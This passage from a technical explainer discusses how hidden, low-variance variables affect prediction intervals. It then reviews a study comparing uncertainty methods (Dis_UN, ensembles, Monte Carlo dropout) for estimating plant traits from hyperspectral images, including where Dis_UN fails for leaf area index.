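How wide the intervals are depends on how much h varied during training. Suppose that the other inputs of that power-plant model do not reveal the temperature. Output changes by 0.5 MW per degree, other noise has a standard deviation of 4 MW, and the training temperatures have a mean of 15 °C. If the model estimates the total noise correctly, its intervals at 38 °C perform as follows:

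| Training records | Standard deviation of temperature | 95% interval | Coverage at 38 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild spring | 0.5 °C | ±7.9 MW | 18% |
| Full year | 8 °C | ±11.1 MW | 46% |

If a model without temperature as an input is trained on a full year of data, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty includes the effect of temperature. Its intervals are wider as a result, but equally wide in hot and mild hours. If the model is trained only on a mild spring, temperature adds almost nothing to that estimate. The low-variance problem therefore also exists for variables that are not inputs, and is harder to detect because there is no input column to inspect.

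A hidden variable can still raise the uncertainty through its effect on other inputs. In the weather data, snow depth and the sun's elevation reflect the season and climate. The ship's inputs do not include its position, so a passage from cold to warm water may barely change them. Even a clear change in the inputs is useful only if the uncertainty method responds to it. For example, a hot day might look entirely normal if it moves exhaust pressure to a common value.

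The ship has a meter for shaft power, so its operator could compare predictions with measurements and notice a growing error that isn't apparent from the inputs. The operator can only do this after the conditions have changed, which may be too late to choose a route or load enough fuel.

### Plant traits from hyperspectral images

Hyperspectral sensors measure reflected light in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. In *Uncertainty Assessment in Deep Learning-based Plant Trait Retrievals from Hyperspectral data*, Cherif, Kattenborn and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on data from 50 vegetation datasets to estimate six plant traits from such measurements. The traits included nitrogen content and leaf area index, the leaf area per unit of ground area.

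Their uncertainty method, Dis_UN, learns how prediction errors grow with distance from the training data:

1. Train the network on 49 datasets, predict the traits in the remaining one and record the absolute errors (the residuals). Repeat this for every dataset.
2. For each test spectrum x, compute its cosine distance to the training spectra z, 1 − x·z/(‖x‖‖z‖). Take the median over the 50 nearest ones.
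3. Do the same with the network's internal features.
4. For each trait, fit a linear quantile regression that uses the two distances to predict a limit that 95% of the errors should stay below.

Dis_UN uses errors from datasets that the network had not seen, whereas standard conformal prediction uses errors from data that resemble the training set. The errors in Dis_UN therefore already include the effect of some real shifts. Its result is also in the trait's own units, unlike a distance alone.

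Changes in the scene affect the network's input, which is the spectrum. The original spectra probably have many low-variance directions, since the researchers smoothed them over 65 nanometres and kept 1,522 bands, which makes neighbouring bands nearly equal. Mahalanobis distance would magnify differences along these directions, but cosine distance gives them no extra weight. If a spectrum differs from a training spectrum by a perpendicular vector one-tenth as long as the training spectrum, the cosine distance between them is about 0.005, whichever perpendicular direction the vector takes.

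For several traits, distance between the original spectra had a much larger coefficient than distance between features (53.7 versus 7.1 for leaf mass per area). Cherif and colleagues suggest that the network's features may leave out spectral differences that did not help predict traits in training. Feature-based detectors can miss shifts for the same reason.

### Errors on unfamiliar vegetation

For vegetation, Cherif and colleagues could compare the uncertainty with measured errors. They multiplied the standard deviations from ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout by 1.96 to obtain 95% limits. They then measured the average gap between each group's actual RMSE and its stated limit, as a fraction of the limit:

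| Method | Average relative gap, range over six traits |
|---|---|
| Dis_UN | 0.44–0.53 |
| Ensemble, disagreement only | 0.12–0.65 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 13.1–20.8 |

Dropout understated the errors by more than a factor of ten. For comparing Dis_UN with the ensemble, the ideal gap is 0.49 rather than zero, because the correct 95% limit is 1.96 times the RMSE if errors are normal. Dis_UN was close to 0.49 for every trait. A gap near zero means that the supposed 95% limit is only about as large as the RMSE and would contain roughly 68% of the errors.

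Cherif and colleagues also report that about 95% of errors fell below Dis_UN's limits. They describe an 80/20 split for fitting and checking the regression. If they split individual samples rather than whole datasets, the fitting and checking data would both include samples from the same datasets, and coverage on a new dataset could be lower. The ensemble may have had a similar or larger advantage, because it reused the 50 networks from the first step, and 49 of them had trained on any given dataset.

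### Clouds, water and other unfamiliar scenes

Cherif and colleagues then applied the methods to a satellite image of the Leipzig area and an aerial image of a lake in the United States. Both contain pixels without vegetation, such as water and shadow, and the satellite image also contains clouds and buildings. The team could not measure error on these pixels, which have no leaf nitrogen, so they compared the distribution of uncertainty there with the distribution on vegetation. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

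| Method | Satellite image, 30 m pixels | Aerial image, 1 m pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Dis_UN | 0.648 | 0.795 |
| Ensemble with predicted noise | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Ensemble, disagreement only | 0.337 | 0.465 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.212 | 0.328 |

Dis_UN had the highest average in both images, and it needs only one pass through the network per prediction. In the satellite image, many urban pixels also contained trees or grass, and Dis_UN gave them lower uncertainty than it gave water or clouds.

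The KS distance does not depend on which group has the higher uncertainty, so it does not reveal that Dis_UN failed for leaf area index. Dis_UN gave water, clouds and shadow lower uncertainty than vegetation for this trait, but its KS distance in the satellite image was still at least 0.63, about the same as for the other traits.

The reversal comes from the errors used to fit the regression. Once a canopy is dense, more leaves hardly change the light it reflects, so the network underestimated the leaf area of the densest vegetation. The spectra of this vegetation resemble each other and lie close to the training data, while those of sparse vegetation vary more and had smaller errors. In the fitted regression, the error in leaf area index therefore falls with distance from the training data, and the regression extrapolated that trend to clouds and open water.
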